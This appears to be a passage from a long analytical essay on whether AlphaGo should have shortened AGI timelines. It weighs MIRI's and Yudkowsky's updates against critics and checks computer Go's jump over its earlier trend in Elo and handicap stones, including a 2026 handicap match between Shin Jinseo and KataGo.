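The practical changes were moderate too. MIRI gave more weight to its relationships with existing AI groups, because a short timeline leaves less time for important new ones to appear. It shifted towards research that could produce results sooner and assumed AGI would resemble present-day machine learning. It also started hiring software engineers and began exploratory work that it planned to keep private at least through late 2017, partly to avoid speeding up AGI. MIRI said it had already been moving towards closer collaboration and different research priorities, and was now doing so faster and more confidently.

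AlphaGo Zero had no part in this update. *Truth From Zero?* records that DeepMind announced the program on 18 October 2017, which was almost six months after MIRI's statement. When MIRI's staff changed their estimates, the strongest Go programs they knew about had learned from human games.

### How AlphaGo could be a sign when there is "no fire alarm"

Yudkowsky published the fire alarm essay on 13 October 2017, five days before the AlphaGo Zero announcement. By "fire alarm" he meant something narrower than evidence of a fire. He could therefore argue that there will be no fire alarm for AGI and still take AlphaGo as a sign of shorter timelines, as he had in his January 2016 post.

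Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, the students did not react or report the smoke. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky attributed this to people's fear of looking foolish. He argued that visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm. People still leave when the alarm rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody will laugh at them.

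In these terms AlphaGo was smoke, which could reasonably change one person's estimate. Yudkowsky wrote that he had "significantly" changed his own view of how hard it is to reproduce the learning ability of the cortex. But AlphaGo could not create general agreement that it was time to act, because anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easier than expected, and such replies had often been right before. Yudkowsky raised the possibility that a computer's victory at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI, but he wrote that finding out would require watching a thousand Earths, and that neither he nor the reader knew the answer.

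The post and the essay are therefore consistent, though the essay expresses much less confidence in what we can learn from any sign. Yudkowsky wrote that after the next breakthrough it would still be hard to guess how many more breakthroughs AGI needed, and that people would probably stay about this uncertain until very near the end. A LessWrong reader compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, you should expect to need 20 more, so your estimate is not a mistake even though it is far off at the end.

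The comparison to a fair die is limited because you already know the die's odds, so nothing that happens before a 1 appears can change your estimate of when it will. AlphaGo can be a sign only if you are unsure about the odds themselves, for example because you don't know how many discoveries AGI still needs. A surprising success can then shift your estimate and still leave you very uncertain.

Much of the essay attacks confident claims that AGI is far away. According to Yudkowsky, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also described questioning a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive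 thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named getting high scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to.

These stories are good reasons to doubt a confident long timeline, but also a confident short one, as Yudkowsky accepted when he wrote that nobody could predict the future of AI in detail. He picked cases in which experts were too pessimistic, so the stories do not show how often experts make that mistake.

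Yudkowsky's survey evidence was more systematic. Researchers who had presented at two major machine learning conferences gave an even chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Those asked instead about every *task* gave 44 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers' numbers had no real basis. A LessWrong reader suggested a milder explanation for the 77-year gap: people asked about occupations had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, and had then pushed "all occupations" later to stay consistent.

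Yudkowsky thought work on making AGI safe should begin immediately even if AGI was decades away, so his advice did not depend on AlphaGo. He borrowed a comparison from Russell: if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing at once.

### How far one result can move a forecast

The argument so far is about direction, and an invented example can show how much the size of the update depends on a single judgement. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that few breakthroughs remain before AGI. If few remain, you give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and if many remain, 10%. Your overall probability is

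$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

Then AlphaGo wins. What matters now is how much likelier its success was if few breakthroughs remain than if many do. Call this ratio $L$. By Bayes' rule, your new probability that few remain is

$$\frac{0.2L}{0.2L + 0.8}$$

Someone who accepts most of Yudkowsky's argument might set $L$ at 2.5. The probability that few breakthroughs remain then rises from 20% to about 38%, and the probability of AGI by 2035 rises from 18% to about 25%. Someone who thinks Go has little to do with the missing breakthroughs might set $L$ at 1.2, and the two probabilities then rise only to 23% and 19%.

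Both people can agree about everything in the match and in DeepMind's paper. They disagree about how likely AlphaGo would have been if AGI were still many breakthroughs away. Accounting for DeepMind's large team and budget moves $L$ closer to 1.

MIRI also cited extra funding and talent, which do not change how many breakthroughs remain but raise the chance of finding them by 2035. If they raised the 50% to 55% and the 10% to 12%, the overall probability would go from 18% to about 21% without any update on AlphaGo. MIRI's "moderately higher" could therefore come from a large update on AlphaGo, or from a small one combined with the effect of more funding and talent.

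By the same arithmetic, anyone who shortened their timelines because AlphaGo succeeded should have lengthened them if it had failed. In the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo* (2016), one commenter asked whether it would have been evidence that AI was far off if nobody had built a winning Go program despite a lot of effort. It would have been. Suppose the chance of success was 50% if few breakthroughs remain and 20% if many do, which gives $L = 2.5$. A failure would then have lowered the probability of AGI by 2035 from 18% to about 15%. The drop is smaller than the rise because failure was more likely than success, and the two balance exactly when weighted by their probabilities.

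### People who updated less

In a thread about DeepMind's paper in the days after its release, one commenter replied that Yudkowsky's argument "proves too much". Chess players use the same cortex as Go players, so when computers won at chess, someone could have claimed that search was the foundation of intelligence and only engineering remained. The same argument would have applied when Go programs reached strong amateur level, since amateurs and professionals have the same kind of brain.

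Yudkowsky's distinction between methods answers part of this. Deep Blue did not learn to evaluate positions as a human player does, whereas AlphaGo at least learned from examples. Two people in the thread brought up TD-Gammon, which is a harder case for him. In the early 1990s, this program trained a neural network by self-play and played backgammon nearly as well as the best humans. It fit much of his description, though for a different game, and more than twenty years later AGI had not arrived.

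The commenter who made the "proves too much" objection also listed things that people could do but neural networks of the time could not without a lot of engineering for each task, such as learning from a single example or in conditions that keep changing. Another participant called AlphaGo a big deal for Go but not for AGI, and suspected that its techniques would not carry over well to problems with chance and hidden information. This person granted that if AGI was going to depend on large, fast neural networks, AlphaGo was a significant piece of engineering toward it.

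Other critics objected that Go is a convenient game for an AI to learn. An agent in the real world often has to work out which of its many past actions led to a success, long after the event and from noisy evidence. A Go game ends soon, with a clear winner, and AlphaGo's self-play training simply made every move in a won game more likely. One commenter concluded that the work contributed nothing to solving AI, then admitted to exaggerating. Others replied that judging which side a position favours is part of the same problem and far from trivial.

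The most detailed argument for shorter timelines came from a commenter who called AlphaGo "another sign that AGI is near". Critics said that neural networks needed far more data than people did. The commenter estimated that a top professional has seen 100,000 to a million games by age 30, or 20 to 200 million positions. AlphaGo's human training data fell within that range, with 160,000 games and about 29 million positions, and a machine could go through a lifetime's experience in a couple of weeks. If so, training a program to do more valuable work, such as expert programming, might be much closer than people thought.

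The comparison is useful but leaves out the roughly 30 million self-play games used to train the value network, far more than any person could see. The upper end of the estimate for humans is also high, since even 100,000 games in ten years is 27 a day. Others in the thread thought this was too many to study properly, though the commenter said students at Go schools skim a great many.

Ilya Shpitser, a commenter who worked on machine learning, said that AlphaGo should move estimates "very little in a sooner direction", and only because it was an example of getting something complex to work. He thought human-level AI was fairly far off but gave no numbers when asked. He considered Go a toy problem because a program that plays it never has to deal with hardware, laws or the physical world. He found self-driving cars more interesting, which reverses Yudkowsky's ranking. Yudkowsky asked how general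 a program's learning method was, while Shpitser looked at whether engineers could make a system work in messy surroundings. He would worry if money and talent poured into systems like that, which is close to the first item on MIRI's list.

Shpitser also complained that people on the forum were changing their minds because Yudkowsky had told them to. Another commenter said they had found the argument good and taken it into account. The opinions of ten people who updated after reading the same post don't count as ten independent judgements.

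Some prominent people concerned about AI risk took less definite positions. On the day of the announcement, before AlphaGo played Lee, Russell told the Future of Life Institute that AlphaGo was very impressive, but that it was hard to say whether its win was as big an event as Kasparov's defeat because Fan Hui was much weaker than the world champion. He added that he could not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer.

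Thornhill (2016), in *Artificial intelligence*, interviewed Nick Bostrom for the Financial Times that July. Bostrom said that AI had progressed faster over the past two years than most people expected, but he was wary of predicting the near future. Researchers might break through a "false wall" and then advance quickly, or they might get bogged down, as they had before. Thornhill, not Bostrom, tied the faster progress to AlphaGo, and Bostrom was describing what other people had expected, so the interview does not show how far his own estimate had moved. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), which Bostrom directed, later reported that he had begun a project on what the AI safety community could do if timelines were short. The notice did not connect the project to AlphaGo, and it can make sense to plan for short timelines without thinking them likely.

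By 2018, the question was whether AI progress had kept up its pace. A LessWrong post that year on the views of the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch said that readers' timelines should probably be shorter than they had been two years earlier. One commenter was doubtful, writing that AlphaGo and the Atari results had been reasonable grounds for updating but were already about two years old. Most progress since then looked to the commenter like incremental work within the same approach, except for Google's new translation system. The commenter was still inclined to expect AGI somewhat sooner, mainly because AI might speed up science and the economy, but worried that this was just a story that came easily to mind.

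The post's author replied that the Atari program, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero had changed their mind. They admitted they had fixated on AlphaGo, said that reading about slower progress in other areas had eased some of their alarm, and decided to soften the claim somewhat.

*Thoughts on short timelines*, a blog post from late 2018, went further and treated the apparent lack of breakthroughs since AlphaGo as evidence for long timelines. Its author did not think AlphaGo was all that exceptional, but argued that even for people who did, nothing comparable seemed to have followed in the more than two years since the Lee match. If AGI were close, the author would have expected ground-breaking progress "all the time", such as a program that could play many games well after training on only one.

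The strength of that argument depends on how often breakthroughs should come if AGI is near. Suppose they come at random, once a year on average if timelines are short and once every five years if they are long. The chance of going two and a half years without one is then about 8% if timelines are short and 61% if they are long, so such a gap is strong evidence for long timelines. If short timelines mean only one breakthrough every three years, the 8% becomes 43%, and the gap is weak evidence. The argument also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. If AlphaGo Zero is a separate milestone, as the LessWrong author listed it, the gap by late 2018 was only about a year.

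## Did computer Go jump ahead of its trend?

Computer Go did jump ahead of its trend, but the size of the jump depends on how you measure playing strength. At their earlier rate of improvement, Go programs would probably have passed the best human players in about 2018, so AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol came roughly two years early. By October 2017, the lead over the earlier trend had grown to about ten years, measured by AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating. The lead is much smaller when measured in handicap stones. In 2026, the world's top-ranked player won a three-game match against one of the strongest Go programs with a handicap of only two stones.

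### The record before AlphaGo

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a report for MIRI, estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. It is the best account of the earlier trend, and it dates from December 2013, two years before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, so Grace could not have chosen the measures to fit AlphaGo's results.

Grace pieced the trend together from patchy records. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup for Go programs could play strong young humans for prizes, which were larger when the program had a smaller handicap. By this measure, progress was slightly under a stone a year but uneven. In one year the record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13, and over another three years it did not change. The prizes measured progress only in two-stone steps, so the record probably looks jumpier than the actual progress was. For later years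 Grace used ratings from KGS, where a version of Zen gained close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013. The estimates for the 1980s are mostly educated guesses. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that the data are poor for the years before programs played on KGS.

About half of the improvement probably came from faster hardware. When researchers doubled the computation available to programs such as Pachi, their strength rose by about 100 Elo points, and each further doubling added less. The rest came from better software, written mostly by individuals, pairs and university groups.

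The other main record is the list of public games on Nick Wedd's site, computer-go.info, in which leading programs played humans of known strength. Each game sets a rough limit on how strong the program was. At the end of 1997, for example, three trainee professionals in Taiwan each gave the program Handtalk an 11-stone handicap. Wedd treats the trainees as amateur 6 dan and the handicap as worth 10½ stones, so an even result would put Handtalk at about 6 kyu. Handtalk won two games and lost one, which suggests it was roughly that strong.

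Wedd lists several weaknesses in the data. The programs' hardware ranged from two-core laptops, at an event in November 2014, to the 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui. The human ratings come from national and online systems that differ considerably. The program in a given game may have been a grade or so weaker than the best program at the time. An error of one stone equals a year of progress at the earlier rate, so these data could reveal a five-year jump but could not reliably reveal a jump of a year or two.

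By 2015, Crazy Stone and Zen had reached amateur 6 dan on KGS. On Wedd's scale, that is three stones below a top professional, who is 9 dan. At a gain of one stone a year, programs would have caught up in about 2018. Crazy Stone's win over a professional with a four-stone handicap implies the same date.

Programmers were using neural networks for Go before AlphaGo became public. Wedd dates their interest in deep convolutional networks to late 2014, and notes that the Japanese company Dwango supported DeepZen, a version of Zen that used them. At Facebook, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu built a program called darkforest. Its network held a rank of 3 dan on KGS without looking ahead, and a version with tree search held 5 dan. The small team had progressed quickly, but darkforest was only about level with the best existing programs, Zen and Crazy Stone. A policy network and tree search were therefore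 not enough to explain AlphaGo's lead. DeepMind had also added a value network and far more hardware.

### The size of the jump in Elo

In January 2016, Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend. DeepMind's paper reported only what people had expected, so it did not support his claim. But DeepMind also published ratings, which allow a rough check of his figure.

The table below starts from Crazy Stone, the highest-rated of the older programs in DeepMind's 2015 tests. The last column shows how many years each gain would have taken at 200 Elo points a year, Christiano's estimate of the earlier rate. Grace's figure of one stone a year would be slightly faster, about 230 points, if a stone equals one amateur dan on KGS.

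| Program | Date | Elo rating | Gain over the program above | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | | |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | October 2015 | 3,140 | 1,211 | 6.1 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | March 2016 | 3,739 | 599 | 3.0 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 |

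When Yudkowsky wrote his post, the only public version of AlphaGo was about six years' worth of progress ahead of Crazy Stone. That is a big jump for one program, but well short of the decade he gave. Two years later his figure looked much better, because DeepMind's programs had gained about 16 years' worth of Elo points.

These ratings are rough. DeepMind gave the programs five seconds a move in the 2015 tests, and a program might do better or worse at a slower pace. The highest ratings rely heavily on games between versions of AlphaGo, and such games tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

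### Allowing for hardware, data and effort

Brundage argued in 2016 that AlphaGo was less surprising once you allowed for what DeepMind had put into it. Sarah Constantin, who blogs as srconstantin, summarized his case: AlphaGo had much more hardware and data behind it than earlier programs, as well as more effort. Brundage also graphed DeepMind's own tests of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, which gave these ratings:

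| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only about 250 points above Crazy Stone, or little more than a year ahead. A second GPU added over 550 points. After that, additional GPUs helped much less, and going from 8 to 280 added only 278 points.

Brundage's argument therefore applies more to the version of AlphaGo that ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs than to the jump itself. The extra hardware added only about one amateur dan. AlphaGo already had most of its lead with 48 CPUs and two GPUs, which a university group could have afforded in 2015. Later versions needed less hardware to play. The version that beat Lee Sedol used 48 of Google's specialized AI chips, while AlphaGo Zero used four, on a single machine.

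The earlier trend of one stone a year already included hardware gains, since computers got faster throughout those three decades. Subtracting all of AlphaGo's hardware advantage before comparing it with that trend would penalize AlphaGo for something that also helped its predecessors. The comparison should subtract only the hardware beyond what programmers would normally have had by 2015.

Data and effort are harder to allow for. Earlier programs had not learned from tens of millions of positions, so their record doesn't show how quickly extra data improves play. On effort, Grace suggested that the number of people working on a problem probably stays roughly stable over a few years, so a sudden jump must have some other cause. That is reasonable for most of the history of computer Go, but not for AlphaGo, because DeepMind's team was many times larger than the one or two people behind a typical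 program.

A later example shows how much such adjustments can matter. Brundage forecast that by the end of 2017 the best AI system would have a median score on Atari games of 300% to 500%, where 100% is the level of a professional games tester. Ape-X reached 434%, so he was right, but it used a great deal of computing power. The best score he knew of from a system with resources like those of 2016 was 223%, so by that standard he was wrong.

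Whether to adjust the ratings for DeepMind's extra hardware, data and staff depends on what you want to know. The unadjusted ratings are enough to tell whether Go programs became stronger faster than their record suggested. Estimating how far DeepMind's ideas were ahead of other people's requires the adjustment, however rough.

### Christiano's estimate

The best-known attempt to put a number on the whole jump comes from a 2021 discussion that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published as a transcript. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been, and he first counted it in stones:

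1. The best programs of 2012 were about 4 to 5 amateur dan.
2. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 to 5 stones stronger, about four years later. Extra hardware during play explained one of those stones, so this version was roughly on trend.
3. AlphaGo Zero was about 8 stones stronger again, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend.
4. Computing power explained about 3 of those stones, which left a lead of perhaps six years.

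He thought the ratings overstated the margin somewhat, but said he would still grant that DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competition. In his view, the version that played Fan Hui was already within one or two stones of the best human players, so beating them soon afterwards was not a big discontinuity. He was more impressed by the strength of the later versions.

After Yudkowsky objected to the use of stones, Christiano redid the sum in Elo. He put DeepMind's best program about 3,200 points above the 2012 program and the earlier rate at about 200 points a year:

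$$\frac{3200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years ahead}$$

The 5 is the number of years that had actually passed. He deducted at least two years for hardware during play and some more for inflated self-play ratings, which left seven to nine years. In a note added later, he said his best guess was "probably 10 years ahead", which he agreed was a lot more than five. He did not explain why his estimate had risen to ten, but said he had also understated how much of the gap came from getting up to Lee Sedol's level.

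Christiano called the program AlphaZero, but he linked to the AlphaGo Zero paper, and 3,200 points fits the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. AlphaZero never played that version, so AlphaZero's lead over the old trend may well be different.

His starting rating for 2012 also looks wrong. Subtracting 3,200 from AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 leaves 1,985, which is close to the rating DeepMind gave Crazy Stone in 2015. By then Crazy Stone was 6 dan on KGS, one or two dan above Christiano's figure for 2012. A 2012 program would therefore have been about 230 to 460 points weaker, and AlphaGo Zero would have been 12 to 14 years ahead of the trend before any deductions. The same error would explain why the Fan Hui version seemed on trend in his first count, since it was 4 to 5 stones better than the programs of 2015, not those of 2012.

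On the other hand, 200 points a year is slightly slower than Grace's rate of one stone a year. If the earlier rate was 230 points a year, Christiano's figure of 11 years falls to 9. Making both corrections gives 10 to 11 years, and subtracting two years for hardware leaves 8 or 9. Correcting for inflated ratings would lower this further by an unknown amount. On these figures, his final guess of ten years is a little high, but not unreasonable.

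### Did the choice of scale matter?

Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure. He worried that someone who went back and recalculated progress in stones might have tried different measures until one made the past look predictable. He asked what the trend in chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. He considered it an enormous leap to go from amateur 5 dan to the top of the professional ranks in four years. He also wondered whether programs had been 5 dan in general or only under narrow conditions, such as particular time limits.

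Christiano replied that he had used "a stone" to mean a fixed Elo difference, the one that corresponds to one stone among amateurs, not an actual handicap between the players concerned. He also said that the graph showing progress of one stone a year predated AlphaGo, so it was not drawn with hindsight. Grace's report, which Yudkowsky's own institute had published, supports him on the date.

If a stone just represents some number of Elo points, switching to Elo should not have changed Christiano's estimate. It rose mainly because he assumed a slower past rate of progress the second time and deducted two years for hardware instead of three stones. Measuring in stones therefore had not hidden a jump. But his two estimates, made within hours of each other, differ by about as much as the whole lead over the trend that he first conceded, which shows how uncertain any such figure is.

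People also disagree about what a straight-line rise in Elo ratings means. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, used the steady rise in chess ratings to argue that exponential growth in computing power can produce less than exponential growth in ability. Readers replied that linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten accepted that the mathematics allows either description. Any measure that grows linearly can be rescaled to grow exponentially. In Elo's case, each gain of 200 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 3.2, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

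Felten still preferred Elo, because chess players had chosen it long before anyone argued about AI. The US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide, which suggests that players regard equal Elo gaps as roughly equal differences in skill.

Constantin found the same pattern in Brundage's graph of AlphaGo's hardware, where exponential growth in hardware gave only linear growth in Elo, or less. She wrote that programmers would also need better algorithms to improve on this. She concluded that deep learning had clearly beaten the earlier trend in image and speech recognition, but not in strategy games. She was writing before AlphaGo Zero, and for Go she relied on DeepMind's comparison of AlphaGo with older programs, which doesn't show a trend over time. She was right that nobody had shown a break from the trend, but this was weak evidence that there had been none. The later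 ratings make a break much harder to deny.

Felten's point does not affect the estimate of how many years ahead AlphaGo Zero was. If you replace Elo with odds, you also have to convert the earlier trend, which then reaches AlphaGo Zero's level in the same year as before. The estimate changes only if you assume that a different measure, such as handicap stones, would have kept rising in a straight line. Among amateurs, a stone and a fixed number of Elo points are nearly interchangeable, so the old record looks straight in both. Above the level of the best humans, a stone may no longer match that number of Elo points, and extending the two trends would then give different predictions.

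### The ten-year threshold and the record in chess

AI Impacts, which has looked for abrupt progress across many technologies, counts an advance as a large discontinuity if it brings at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. No single step from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Zero reaches that threshold. The biggest, from Crazy Stone to the Fan Hui version, was about six years. Together, the steps brought about 16 years of progress in two years, before deductions for hardware and inflated ratings. There is a case for treating them as a single advance, because one team made all the AlphaGo versions as a continuous project. But after the deductions, the total is close enough to ten years that it could fall on either side.

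Computer chess had no similar jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. Ratings rose very regularly, and no jump reached ten years' worth of progress. The largest was four years' worth, in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. The association moved to faster computers that same year, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. According to Grace, chess programs gained about 50 points a year, so the hardware may account for more than two of those four years. Two other rating lists also show a large jump at about that time without a change of hardware, so better software must explain part of it.

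When Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he expected the chess graph to look like, Yudkowsky said he had no strong opinion but guessed that it would jump a bit for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for DeepMind's programs. The Swedish list can't be used to test this guess directly because the association runs programs on standard computers. The list therefore leaves out both Deep Blue, which needed its own chips, and AlphaZero.

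AlphaZero beat Stockfish by about 100 Elo points in their first match and by only about 50 in the later 1,000-game match, where most games were draws. At the usual rate of progress in chess, these margins suggest that AlphaZero was one or two years ahead. Nearly the same method had put DeepMind about ten years ahead in Go.

Christiano attributed the contrast to how few people had invested in Go programs, which left much more to improve. Chess programs also had little room left to improve. Felten cited research that put perfect play at a rating of about 3,600, with Stockfish at around 3,400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500. If that is right, even a perfect chess program would have been only 200 points, or four years of progress, ahead of Stockfish, so no method could have produced a ten-year jump in chess by 2017. AlphaZero's small lead is therefore weak evidence that DeepMind's ideas were only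 a small improvement.

### Thirty years or a few months?

Two descriptions of how fast Go programs improved sound incompatible. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs took about 30 years to get from human beginner level to the level of the best players. MIRI said in 2017 that they went from below the worst professionals to far above the best in a few months.

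Grace's 30 years run from 1987 to 2017. Programs could already beat beginners by 1987, although the early data are too poor to show exactly when they first could. In 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in three games. Three wins are too few to prove that AlphaGo was the better player, but AlphaGo Zero later won 89 out of 100 games against a version of that program. By Elo arithmetic, AlphaGo Zero would be the favourite against Ke Jie if the version he played in May 2017 had more than an 11% chance of beating him in any one game.

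Both descriptions can be true because professionals occupy a small part of the human range. On Wedd's scale, about 38 stones separate a 30-kyu beginner from a 9-dan professional, but the weakest professionals are only 2⅔ stones below the strongest, or about 7% of the range. A program that started as a beginner and gained one stone a year would take over three decades to reach professional level, then less than three years to pass every professional.

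AlphaGo still improved faster than the earlier trend. Fan Hui and Lee Sedol were 2⅓ stones apart on the same scale, a gap that would have taken more than two years to cross at the earlier rate. AlphaGo beat Lee five months after it beat Fan, about two years sooner than the trend implied. The rest of the difference between these "few months" and Grace's 30 years arises because the two professionals were close in strength.

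### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

All the estimates of AlphaGo Zero's strength come from games between programs. In July 2026, a match in Seoul measured more directly how far a top program is above the best human. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo, an open-source program by the American researcher David Wu that Korean professionals use for training. The organizers wanted to mark ten years since the Lee Sedol match. Lee Ha-young (2026) reported in *2점 깔고 도전합니다* that someone had proposed a match between Shin and AlphaGo in April, but Google opposed it.

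Shin started each of the three games with two stones on the board. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move throughout. Shin chose the handicap. He said that beating an AI in an even game was now impossible, that three stones would probably favour him, and that two seemed worth a try.

Shin lost the first game and won the other two. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports that he won the second by 4½ points after 299 moves, and that KataGo had to stop computing during his turns. The newspaper put his head start at about 17 points. He planned to settle large areas early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수* (Kwon Jun-young, 2026) reports that he won the last game by 11½ points.

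Some coverage made this sound like a reversal of 2016. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, does not mention the handicap. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie played AlphaGo without one, and Shin's result gives no reason to think a human could win an even game today. The Hong Kong Economic Journal, in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo* (2026), reported that Shin began the final game 18½ points ahead, with a 99% estimated chance of winning. He had lost the first game with the same two-stone handicap, so 99% was clearly not a human's chance of beating KataGo from that position.

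The match suggests that KataGo, at 20 seconds a move, is around two stones stronger than the best human. Three games are too few to tell whether the figure is one and a half or two and a half, but the results fit Shin's view that three stones would be too many. KataGo would presumably have done better with more time, or if allowed to compute during Shin's turns.

A two-stone handicap is surprisingly small given the Elo ratings. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 was rated 3,739, and that score implies a rating of about 3,500 for Lee. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is nearly 1,700 points above Lee's, the equivalent of seven amateur dan. The mismatch has several possible explanations. Games between related programs may have inflated AlphaGo Zero's rating, and Shin, who has trained with strong programs for years, may be much better than Lee was in 2016. A handicap stone is also probably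 worth far more Elo points at this level than among amateurs, because the players waste so little of the advantage. The match can't show how much each contributed.

If Yudkowsky took Christiano's 8 stones as handicap stones, he was right to find them surprising. He said he would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones.

The jump therefore looks much smaller in handicap stones than in Elo. Crazy Stone and Zen were at about 6 dan in 2015, and at one stone a year, programs would have reached about 8 dan by late 2017. If AlphaGo Zero was no more than two stones above a 9-dan professional, it was at most about three years ahead of that trend, compared with roughly ten years in Elo. The same trend would have put programs at 17 dan by 2026, eight stones above the best professionals. KataGo is far weaker than that, and because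 perfect play limits how strong a program can be, it's quite possible that none will ever reach that level.

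## Would a jump in Go make a jump to general AI more likely?

If computer Go did jump about ten years ahead of its trend, that makes a similar jump on the way to AGI more likely, but probably only a little. Go is one case among many, and few people had worked on it before DeepMind did.

The inference is mainly about takeoff speed, but it also matters indirectly for timelines. People who think AGI is far off often point out how slowly AI is improving at some ability, but slow progress is weaker evidence for their view if a jump could interrupt it.

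How much less reassuring depends on the size of the jump. Suppose present trends put AGI 30 years away. A ten-year jump would bring it forward to 20 years from now. If the jump in Go raised your probability of a ten-year jump toward AGI from 10% to 20%, your expected wait would fall by only a year, from 29 years to 28, although your chance of AGI within 20 years would double.

### One jump among many trends

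AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the observation that jumps worth more than ten years of progress are rare in any technology. AI Impacts had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases. The paper then reviews reasons why AGI might be an exception. One of these, "Awesome AlphaZero", is that AlphaZero was a jump, at least in the ability to play several games with the same system, so similar technologies may be unusually prone to jumps.

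AI Impacts doubted whether anyone had cared enough about playing several games with one system to work on it. A measure that nobody has tried to improve can rise sharply the first time somebody tries. DeepMind had been interested in general game-playing since at least its Atari program, so the measure wasn't completely neglected, but one company's interest doesn't amount to a long record of competition.

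AI Impacts also argued that even a real jump, if it was the only one among recent advances in many areas, would barely raise how often we should expect jumps. It would also give no particular reason to expect the next one at AGI.

How much the rate rises depends on which trends you count. To take invented numbers, if 5 of 100 technologies had jumped, adding Go would make it 6 of 101, and the rate would go from 5% to 5.9%. Now suppose you count only AI, and had seen ten abilities improve without a jump. A standard rule for small samples, which adds one to the number of jumps and two to the number of cases, gives

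$$\frac{0+1}{10+2} \approx 8\% \text{ before Go}, \qquad \frac{1+1}{11+2} \approx 15\% \text{ after it}$$

So people who think AI is unlike other technologies can reasonably update more on Go. But people talk about Go because it jumped, which makes it a biased sample. In the 2021 discussion with colleagues, Christiano said that translation, self-driving cars and image recognition had shown no big jumps, just "a long slog". Each steady trend like these brings the 15% back down.

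AI Impacts had not investigated whether AlphaZero was a jump, or looked especially closely for jumps elsewhere in AI, so its entry shouldn't count as a finding that there were none. It said that if recent AI had included at least one substantial jump, on a measure people were already trying to improve, it would have raised its estimate of the chance of a jump to general AI by more than the change in the base rate. A recent jump in AI would also suggest that the many people who expect sudden progress were right to, even though AI Impacts had found no good explicit argument for expecting it.

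Playing strength at Go nearly meets that standard. The jump in Elo was roughly ten years' worth of progress, and people had been writing Go programs for decades, but their efforts may not have been serious enough to count.

### How few people had worked on Go

Christiano thought they were not, since there had been "extremely little investment" in playing better Go. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* (2016) put the AlphaGo team at 20 people. Silver said in IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) that the team spent about two years on the project before the Lee Sedol match, which makes up to 40 person-years of work.

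When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speed in September 2021, Christiano said that fields "pull an AlphaGo" when the best program goes from being one programmer's work to being a large laboratory's. He suggested plotting Elo against research spending as well as against time. He guessed the curve would look unremarkable, but admitted he didn't know in much detail what had happened in board games.

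A rough version of his check can use person-years instead of spending. The AlphaGo that beat Lee was rated 1,810 points above Crazy Stone, a gain of about 45 points for each of DeepMind's 40 person-years. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, a two-person team would have gained 100 points per person-year, so by this measure DeepMind was less efficient than its predecessors and there was no jump. But the small teams also learned from one another. If those 200 points a year took the work of 20 people across the whole field (20 is a made-up number), the earlier rate was 10 points per person-year, and DeepMind's was more than four times as high. The investment explanation is plausible, but whether it explains the whole jump depends on whether you count one team's effort or the whole field's.

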